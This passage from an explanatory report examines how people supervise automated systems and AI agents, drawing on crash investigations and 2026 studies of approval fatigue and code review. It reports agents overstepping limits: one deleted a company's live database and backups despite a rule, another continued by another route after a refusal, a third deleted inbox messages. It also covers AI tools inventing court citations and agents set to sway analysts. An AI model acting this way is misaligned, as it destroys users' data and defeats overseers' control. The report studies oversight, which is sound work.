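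Uber had designed its software not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to do so. It had also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash, and its system avoided the pedestrian in 17, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The Board thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate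 safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of the tests.

Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, objects to this ranking. The Board accepted that people become less watchful when they monitor automation, so it is strange to call the operator's inattention the cause and the company's failure to plan for it only a contributing factor. Uber could also reduce the risk more reliably than the operator could, because it needed only one decision to leave the Volvo's braking system enabled, while she had to stay alert for every minute of every shift. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving.

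### Tesla's Autopilot, 2018

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and adjusts its speed, but the driver must be ready to take over at any moment. On 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) is the official report.

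The driver knew that Autopilot had trouble at that spot. Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that it had steered towards the same area a few days earlier, that he had corrected it, and that he had told relatives this had happened several times. On the day of the crash, a strategy game was active on his phone. Like the driver, the students in Skitka's experiment knew that their automated aid could be wrong, but they followed most of its wrong instructions.

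Tesla said the crash could have happened only if the driver was not paying attention. According to CollisionWeek (2020), the Board blamed Autopilot's limitations as well as the driver's over-reliance on it and his distraction, probably by the game.

In another crash that year, in Culver City, California, a Tesla using Autopilot drove into a parked fire truck at about 31 mph after the car in front changed lanes. Autopilot had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds of the 29 minutes it was in use, or about 4% of the time, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Reveals Overconfidence in Tesla's Autopilot Led to Crash* (2019). It issued several warnings in the last 14 minutes but kept driving. The NTSB included Autopilot's design, which permitted the driver to disengage from driving, in the probable cause.

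Change came slowly after the first fatal Autopilot crash. In 2017 the Board recommended that carmakers do more to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had not replied by September 2019, though other manufacturers had given acceptable answers, according to Fortune (2019). In its February 2020 findings on the Mountain View crash, the Board made nine new recommendations, some to Apple and other phone makers, and repeated seven old ones. Electrek reports that after a third fatal crash, at Delray Beach, Florida, the Board also criticised the federal road-safety regulator for having no way to verify that carmakers had built in adequate safeguards.

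### Invented cases in court filings

A lawyer who asks an AI tool for cases that support an argument may receive invented ones with plausible names, courts and dates. The lawyer cannot identify them from the text alone, but can look up each case in a legal database before the filing deadline.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about material invented by AI. It contained an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

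In May 2026, a federal court in northern California sanctioned a lawyer in Gregoire v. Board of Trustees of SF BART for citing a single invented case. The lawyer had to pay $1,000, take further legal training, and send the court's order to the client and the Bar.

Skipping these checks is much harder to defend than skipping a check on an ordinary invoice. Even if only one reference in a hundred is invented, a filing with 20 references has an 18% chance of containing at least one invented reference. Checking all 20 takes 40 minutes at two minutes each, which is worthwhile if an undetected invention would take the lawyer more than about four hours to deal with. A court hearing, a new filing and an explanation to the client could easily take longer than that.

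Tools made for lawyers are not reliable enough to change this conclusion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools gave invented or false information at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. The library also describes a new court rule in one US state that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker.

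Judges in these cases ask whether the lawyer met a professional duty. Unlike transport investigators, they have little reason to ask, for example, whether the firm allowed time for checking or why the tool showed real and invented cases in the same way.

### PocketOS, 2026

In April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database and its backups in nine seconds. An AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, used for testing. When it ran into a mismatch between login details, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, to fix the problem.

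Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* describes the failures that made the deletion possible. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage website domains, but Railway gave every token full powers. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same place as the live data. PocketOS had not set up the agent to require a person's approval before destructive commands.

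PocketOS had a written rule that the agent must never run such commands unless the user asked. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reports that when the company's founder, Jer Crane, demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". A language model can write a plausible explanation of an action whether or not it describes what produced the action, so this may not be the confession that many headlines called it. Crane's remark that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" is more useful, because PocketOS had relied on a written instruction when it needed a restriction that blocked the commands.

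Nobody could have stopped the deletion by watching the agent. Crane or his staff could have prevented the data loss beforehand by keeping the token out of the agent's reach, storing a backup elsewhere or requiring approval for deletions. Approval would have helped only if the request stated clearly that the volume held live data, since a supervisor who believed the agent was working in staging might well have approved it.

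The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Accounts of the recovery differ. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the latest restore point was months old and that the company could not fully recover its recent data. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says the company got its data back two days later. Railway has since added a delay before deletions.

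Most of what the public knows about the deletion comes from Crane, who published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he emphasized the systems around the model more than its decision, and pointed out that Railway itself promotes AI coding agents to customers. He may be right, but he is a customer with a grievance, and no independent investigator has compared his account with Railway's records.

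### How the cases compare

| Case | What one person was supervising | Time to act | Would paying attention have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | One ship, with several instruments | Hours | Yes |
| Tornado | One battery, tracking many aircraft | About a minute | Doubtful |
| F-18 | Several batteries | Very short | Disputed |
| Uber | One car | 5.6 seconds | Probably |
| Tesla, Mountain View | One car | Seconds, though he had noticed the fault days before | Probably |
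| Invented court cases | Usually one tool | Until the filing deadline | Yes, if the lawyer looked the cases up |
| PocketOS | One agent | Nine seconds | No |

Only the F-18 case clearly involved one person supervising several automated systems. The tactical director had to remember which mode the batteries were in, and a single order to all of them had an effect that nobody intended. Someone who sends one instruction to several agents with different permissions faces the same danger. Otherwise, these accidents give little evidence about how many systems one person can handle. In the two fatal car crashes, a phone drew attention away from the road, much as writing a letter would distract a manager from an agent's work.

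The people who designed or deployed the systems bear most of the responsibility in the Patriot and PocketOS cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, with no IFF reply and little outside information, and they did what the Army had taught them. In Tempe, the operator's phone use was a serious failure, but Uber had removed the equipment that might have made up for it.

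Responsibility for the grounding of the Royal Majesty is more evenly shared. The autopilot's manufacturer offered classroom and simulator courses, and the ship's owner bought none. Several companies had built a system that could fail silently. But the second officer had hours of visible warnings and gave the master false information. Individual responsibility is greatest for the invented court cases, since looking up a reference takes little time and no special equipment.

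The NTSB's "probable cause" is a judgement about how an accident came about, and the agency does not assign fault or blame. Newspapers and employers may still read a probable cause as blaming the person it names.

### What accidents can and cannot prove

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were. In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley calls this "an obvious example of hindsight bias". The crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged, and he doubts they knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

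The second officer on the Royal Majesty is harder to judge. Distant red lights and a buoy that did not appear on radar could each have had a harmless explanation, and the connection between them is obvious only to someone who knows the ship was 17 miles off course. The NTSB thought he could reasonably have ignored a fishing boat's radio call to a cruise ship in the area, because the position the boat gave was so far from where he believed he was. But he had orders to report a missing buoy, and disobeying them was wrong whatever happened afterwards.

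The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because accident reports cover only voyages that went wrong. Suppose officers skip the comparison between GPS and Loran-C on 800 of 1,000 voyages, and GPS fails on 1% of voyages whether or not they skip it. Eight ships run aground. On two others, an officer notices the difference and corrects the course, so nobody investigates. Every accident report will then mention a skipped check, although 792 of the 800 ships that skipped it arrived safely. If officers had skipped the check on only 100 voyages, there would be one accident, and its report would be much the same. The reports show that the check could have prevented the groundings, but not how often officers skip it.

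For the same reason, the three fatal Autopilot crashes cannot show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. That would require knowing how many miles people drive with it, on which roads, and how often drivers crash there without it. Judging Patriot also requires weighing the shootdowns against the missiles it destroyed, which a list of accidents leaves out.

Charlotin's list includes only filings in which someone caught the fabrication. Its growth reflects more use of AI, but probably also that judges and opponents have learned to look for fabrications. An analysis published by Stanford CIS found that invented cases usually come from the plaintiff's side, which again could mean either that plaintiffs' lawyers check less or that their opponents check more.

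News reports favour spectacular failures, such as a deleted database or the loss described in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. They rarely cover errors like an agent putting last year's price into a budget, which the client may never notice. Such silent errors could cost more in total than dramatic ones, but we can't tell from collections of incidents.

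In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on how automation affects the people who run air-defence systems. After the shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". The paper is stronger evidence than an explanation written afterwards because it is free of hindsight, although people seldom revisit old warnings about accidents that never happened. The Army also had reports of near misses from the 1991 Gulf War, and some of the same kinds of incident had occurred in its own tests, so it could have learned much of this without losing an aircraft.

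## How well people check the work of AI agents

When someone catches an agent's mistake in time, there is usually no accident and no report, so researchers have to plant mistakes and count how many people notice them. Two experiments in 2026 did this with coding agents. One tested people approving an agent's actions, and the other tested people reviewing its finished code.

### Approving one action at a time

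A coding agent that asks before every command may interrupt its user dozens or hundreds of times a day. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so reading them rarely changes the outcome, and over time people stop paying attention, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as a side effect of Claude Code, which then asked by default before running commands or changing files.

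Anthropic later measured the effect and published the results in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one routine permission request changed to show a plainly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

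Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its automated check, a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company's figures allow a fuller comparison:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

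The testers' misses were almost independent of the automated check's, with a correlation of about 0.09. A second checker is normally valuable when its misses are independent of the first's, but these testers refused very few commands. They stopped six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue may explain that fall, but not why testers approved about 83% of the commands early on, when they had seen few requests. Some may have picked up the habit of approving requests in their own work. Others were probably concentrating on the coding task, as people with several tasks did in the laboratory studies of complacency. A request can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let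 AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests show a command without showing what it will do to the user's files.

Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless requests, so we can't tell whether they failed to recognise dangerous requests or were reluctant to refuse them. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission requests in ordinary work. If the testers refused harmless requests at that rate throughout, their sensitivity (d′), which is zero when someone can't tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, would be about 0.8 overall and about 0.2 after 50 requests.

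The test was artificial in ways that could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Each tester met only one dangerous request, and it was an obvious one. In ordinary work it is often unclear whether an action goes too far, for example when an agent wants to delete old files that may belong to a colleague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an earlier version of the automated check, focusing on ambiguous cases like this.

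Anthropic also sells the product that contains the automated check, and it published the test to explain why it was making the check the default. Its earlier results were worse. In March, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and Anthropic wrote that it was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high. The programmer Simon Willison noted that even the August figure leaves 11% of dangerous actions unblocked. These limits don't improve the testers' 13.6% result, but the experiment compared the check with what typical testers did, and a careful reviewer might do much better.

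People also do better when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are threats. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player missed one threat in three, while Anthropic's testers missed six in seven. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The game is also a hobby project with different commands and self-selected players, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from expecting threats.

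### What approval rates show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. At that rate of danger, users must also be rejecting some safe requests, perhaps because they want the agent to take a different approach. Someone who reads every request can have the same approval rate as someone who reads none, so the experiment was needed to tell them apart.

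Users' responses to plans are a more informative comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read them and have opinions about them. Plans are written in ordinary language, come up much less often than permission requests and concern something the user cares about. But rejecting a plan mostly means asking for a better one, and the figure does not show how many bad plans people approve.

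Many users let agents act without asking permission. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. Some cases involved both.

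*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so it is not necessarily a sign of growing trust. Refusing a request does not always stop the agent. One participant refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the participant could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

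Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose which mode to work in, perhaps according to the task, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

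Current versions of Claude Code start with the automated check switched on, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, so few new users now face this choice in its old form.

### Reviewing finished code

An agent's finished work gives a reviewer more information than a one-line request, and the reviewer can usually take as long as they like. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check such work. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, try it on their own examples and question the agent. Before participants handed in each task, the code had to pass a set of automatic tests, which the researchers told them covered only basic functions.

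In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a failure that the tests reported, and one with a defect that the tests missed. In one task, the program had to work out what each member owed, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

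| Participants | Silent defects found and fixed |
|---|---|
| Everyone, first round | 28% (10 of 36) |
| Everyone, second round | 51% (18 of 35) |
| Beginners (6 people), both rounds | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people), both rounds | 39% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people), both rounds | 57% |

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. One participant then suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Supervisors at work don't usually get this feedback, so the first round is probably closer to ordinary practice. Even that round may overstate how well people check, since a third of the programs had a hidden defect and another third failed visibly, which would make most people suspicious.

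Programming skill helped, although the groups of beginners and advanced programmers were small. People who often gave AI agents long tasks were no more thorough than others and no better at finding defects. This fits the results from Anthropic's coding sessions, where success depended on how well people knew the task.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where checking broke down in the 71 attempts that involved a silent defect:

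| Step | Attempts that reached it | Share of those at the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something specific to the task that could go wrong | 40 | 62% |
| Produced a result that revealed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised what the result meant | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 87% |

Two more participants fixed their defects without going through all of these steps.

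Nearly everyone checked something, so laziness is a poor explanation for the misses. Most people who failed ran the example they already had, or asked the agent to "check" its code, without working out what might be wrong. In the second round, the share who did extra checking stayed at about 91%, but more people chose a relevant check and understood the result. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not understand what it meant.

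Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with their usual ratings. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught it. Supervisors may therefore learn more by asking themselves whether they checked as carefully as usual than by asking whether they are sure.

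Participants who found the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Part of the difference is the time it took to repair the code, so five more minutes of reading would not necessarily have revealed the error. Careful supervision still reduces the number of agents one person can manage. If agents run for 20 minutes at a time, the fan-out formula allows a supervisor who spends 5.8 minutes on each one to keep just over four running, compared with fewer than three at 10.8 minutes each.

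### How long a warning lasts

A visible failure should make people more suspicious of the next piece of work. Participants found a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task straight after a visible failure, but in one of 11 when they had seen one correct program in between.

Vigilance that fades after a single success cannot fully explain this result, though it would fit the habit of trusting a system again once it works. If the warning had simply worn off, detection should have returned to its earlier level. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure found it 39% of the time, compared with one in 11 (9%) here. Chance is a strong candidate for what else contributed, because the 11 cases come from only six people. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they describe the evidence as suggestive. The experiment does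 cast doubt on the idea that one bad experience will keep a supervisor careful for long. Across all the orders, participants did about as well before a visible failure as after one.

The detection rates also depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants found the refund error 75% of the time, but only 8% noticed that another program merged back-to-back classes into one. With a different set of defects, the overall rate could easily have been 20% or 60%. The programs were short, and some participants said the stakes felt low. The experiment therefore shows that people miss defects while checking and feeling confident, but it can't be used to estimate how often they miss them in professional work.

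### Shortcuts that developers use

The experiments gave people tasks that someone else had chosen. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents in their own jobs (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). All three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers.

The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, worked out a plan with it and broke large jobs into pieces that they could test separately. Few watched the agent work. Because the pieces were small, the agent soon finished and the developers could look at the result. Agents now run for much longer, so this practice may have changed.

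Reviewing the result was the part they talked about most, and they had found ways to shorten it:

| Shortcut | What the developer avoids | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | Following what the agent did | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Treating passing tests as proof | Reading the code | The tests may not cover the requirement that the agent broke |
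| Skimming the code, the summary or the agent's reasons | Reading closely | Wrong work can look plausible |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Learning the subject | The developer can't recognise an error |

*Looks Fine to Me* in effect evaluates the second shortcut, since every silent defect passed the tests. One of the developers argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the customer wanted. That is true, but someone would have to write and check those tests, which requires the knowledge of what could go wrong that many participants lacked.

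People who trust an agent on unfamiliar subjects check its work least on the subjects they know least about, which is the opposite of what supervision needs. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted "I'm not a judge of Go". Another gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI models often make the same mistakes.

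Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, and they found that developers adjusted them to the work. One developer approved "every single line" of code in a large shared system, because colleagues would need to understand it to make decisions. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes made only for a demonstration. The developers described which shortcuts they use and why, but the researchers did not check the code, so they cannot establish how many errors the shortcuts let through. Nor can they establish how common each shortcut is, because they studied only 17 experienced developers, mostly from one company.

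### Decisions with no single right answer

Many of the decisions a supervisor has to check are neither right nor wrong. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic studied such decisions with 50 professional analysts, who used Claude Code to work out whether a fictional advice programme for farms was effective. This account is based on Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, and UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*.

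The analysts had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. Each choice had two reasonable options, and the researchers secretly told each agent to favour one of them, picked at random. The agent could argue for its side but could not misrepresent the data. Without any influence from the agents, analysts would have chosen the favoured option about half the time. They chose it 86% of the time, the rate expected if the agents had decided 72% of the choices and the rest had been random.

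Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining at least one choice, but only 15% said they came from AI. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

The agent's side was chosen at random, so many of the analysts who followed it would presumably have accepted the opposite argument. None of them made an error by following it, and changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is often sensible. The agents had less effect on the final recommendation. When they favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when they favoured something else. The researchers explained that the final recommendation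 depended more on the numerical results. People seem to judge more independently when they can check an argument against something outside the conversation.

The experiment covered one task and used agents deliberately set up to take sides, so it measures how far an agent can sway a supervisor more than how often this happens. It also makes the fact that users reject 39% of plans less reassuring, because a user may reject a plan that clearly misses the point and still accept debatable choices in the plans they approve.

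### Giving up oversight or moving it

People clearly read permission requests less carefully than the designers intended. They may be giving up oversight, or they may be shifting it to where it does more good, such as the plan, the finished result or the moment when an agent visibly goes wrong.

The main evidence for the second interpretation is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), an analysis of how people use Claude Code.

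| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude acts without asking for approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the point where Claude stops. Experienced users interrupt Claude nearly twice as often as less experienced users, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that they have changed how they supervise, letting Claude work and stepping in when something needs redirecting. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a commentary on these figures, agrees that they show a more nuanced picture than the claim that nobody reviews anything.

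The two trends are averages, however, and may describe different people. Some experienced users could be letting the agent act without approval and not watching it, while others keep approvals on and interrupt more often. The most experienced users are also unusual. The analysis of automatic approval covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that much may have been confident from the start, and those who disliked working this way may have left.

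People also interrupt Claude for reasons other than to correct it. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and 32% were to provide missing technical context or correct Claude. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had got enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions can evidently change for reasons that have little to do with how carefully people are watching.

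A better test would look at whether the same people who relax one kind of check strengthen another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they review code and approve actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference is small enough to be chance.

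Even careful code review does not catch a harmful action that leaves no trace in the code. An agent can delete data or read a password file and still produce a good program. Developers who review only the code have stopped checking the agent's actions, though they may think they have just moved their checking to a better place.

Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with other precautions. These developers approved actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could reach. How much autonomy people granted depended much more on the person than on the kind of work. Differences between people accounted for 28% of the variation, and the kind of work for only 2%. If developers were mainly focusing their attention where mistakes matter most, the kind of work should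 matter more. Developers were somewhat stricter about planning and security than about testing, but those who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving more without close review for six of the seven kinds of action.

Developers who knew of the dangers did not check agents' work more carefully. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it is not only because heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

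Some of the survey results support the more hopeful interpretation. Of the developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Those who inspected the exact code changes approved four sensitive kinds of action less casually. Developers stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command. They focused on whether the agent was doing what they wanted, which explains why they reject so many plans and so few commands. This focus makes sense for getting the work done, but it leaves dangerous actions with little scrutiny.

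The survey relies on what people remember and are willing to admit. It also counts any approval without close review, including approvals of familiar, low-risk actions that didn't need it. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because respondents had finished too quickly, which probably improved the data but may have removed some honest answers. The survey is therefore better evidence that careful reviewing and careful approving are separate habits than of how much harm careless approving does.

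On this evidence, people have moved some of their oversight to plans and finished work, and given up some of it. They also stop agents that go in the wrong direction. But the testers who approved a plainly dangerous command could not have corrected that mistake by reviewing the result if the command had been irreversible. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* reviewed finished work with time to spare and still missed about half or more of the silent defects.

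No study has yet measured what experienced users catch after they switch off approvals. Researchers could plant a harmful action in the work of an agent that runs without asking, and count how many users interrupt it before it takes effect. They would need to include both quick and slow actions, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds. Wu and colleagues propose that future research examine a related question, whether people who watch an agent and interrupt it read its approval requests less closely.

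## Ways to make supervision work

Urging supervisors to concentrate harder does little. Such urging made no difference in the laboratory studies of watchkeeping, and developers who had heard of security problems with agents approved more actions without checking them closely than developers who had not. Other remedies change what supervisors have to decide, how often, and in what state of mind. Some evidence supports several of these remedies, but researchers have tested few on people who supervise AI agents.

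### Fewer and larger decisions

A supervisor can review a plan before the agent starts, or let the agent finish a sensible unit of work and review it as a whole, instead of approving every command. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the second method, batch review, because a person can judge related actions side by side. If the manager's travel agent books a flight landing at 23:40 and a taxi for 21:00, each booking looks fine alone, and the mistake is obvious only when the two are seen together.

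Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so people engage more with larger decisions. That does not show that they catch more errors, and nobody seems to have compared batch review with step-by-step approval by planting the same mistakes in both. With batch review, mistakes take effect before anyone looks. Batches therefore suit work that the manager can undo, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) advises builders to make more work reversible through drafts, trial runs and a recycle bin for deleted files. Batches are still small in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

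A larger batch also leaves more to read. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions instead of a long list of steps. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully and their confidence rose. Such a display saves time, but a supervisor who feels surer without being more accurate may check less carefully next time.

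### Rules for when an agent must stop and ask

Rules made in advance should spare the supervisor from making the same decision repeatedly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 served the day's goals. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond them.

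One group decided whether to allow each action. In another, an AI model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the person. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four things: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | AI check, then the person | The person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
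| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was waiting, and then they usually said yes. "Never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, but under "ask" rules people stopped only 66 of 199. Perhaps people who have set a rule feel already protected, but Yan did not test why approvals rose.

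The study was short and nobody's money was at stake. Yan also decided which actions went too far, and one of them, phoning the airport to confirm the flight, is something many travellers would welcome. The gap between the rules group and the group that approved everything held up after statistical correction, but the gap with the AI-check group did not. It is still fairly clear that a rule saves the manager's attention only if it leaves nothing more to decide.

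The agent's software also has to enforce the rule. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox. Enforcement can still fail, because it depends on correctly identifying which tools spend money or delete files. When Yan had an AI model sort tools into categories, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it was meant to block.

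### Automated checks for routine risks

An automated check does not get tired, and Anthropic's check blocked most of the dangerous commands that its testers approved. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a safety company, hide attacks in records of real coding work, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after changes. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

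How people respond to a check matters as much as the check itself. In Yan's study, the AI model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half. If a check only prompts for approval, the outcome depends on the person's habits, so checks should by default block actions that are both dangerous and seldom necessary.

Reid and colleagues would let automated policy handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, and have people handle those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or visible to outsiders. How much work this leaves for people depends partly on how well a system identifies its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

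An AI checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks, a problem also seen in teams of agents. A plain program avoids this for simple rules because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement. For example, it can check whether a weekday matches a date or whether a payee is on a list of known suppliers.

### Committing to a view first

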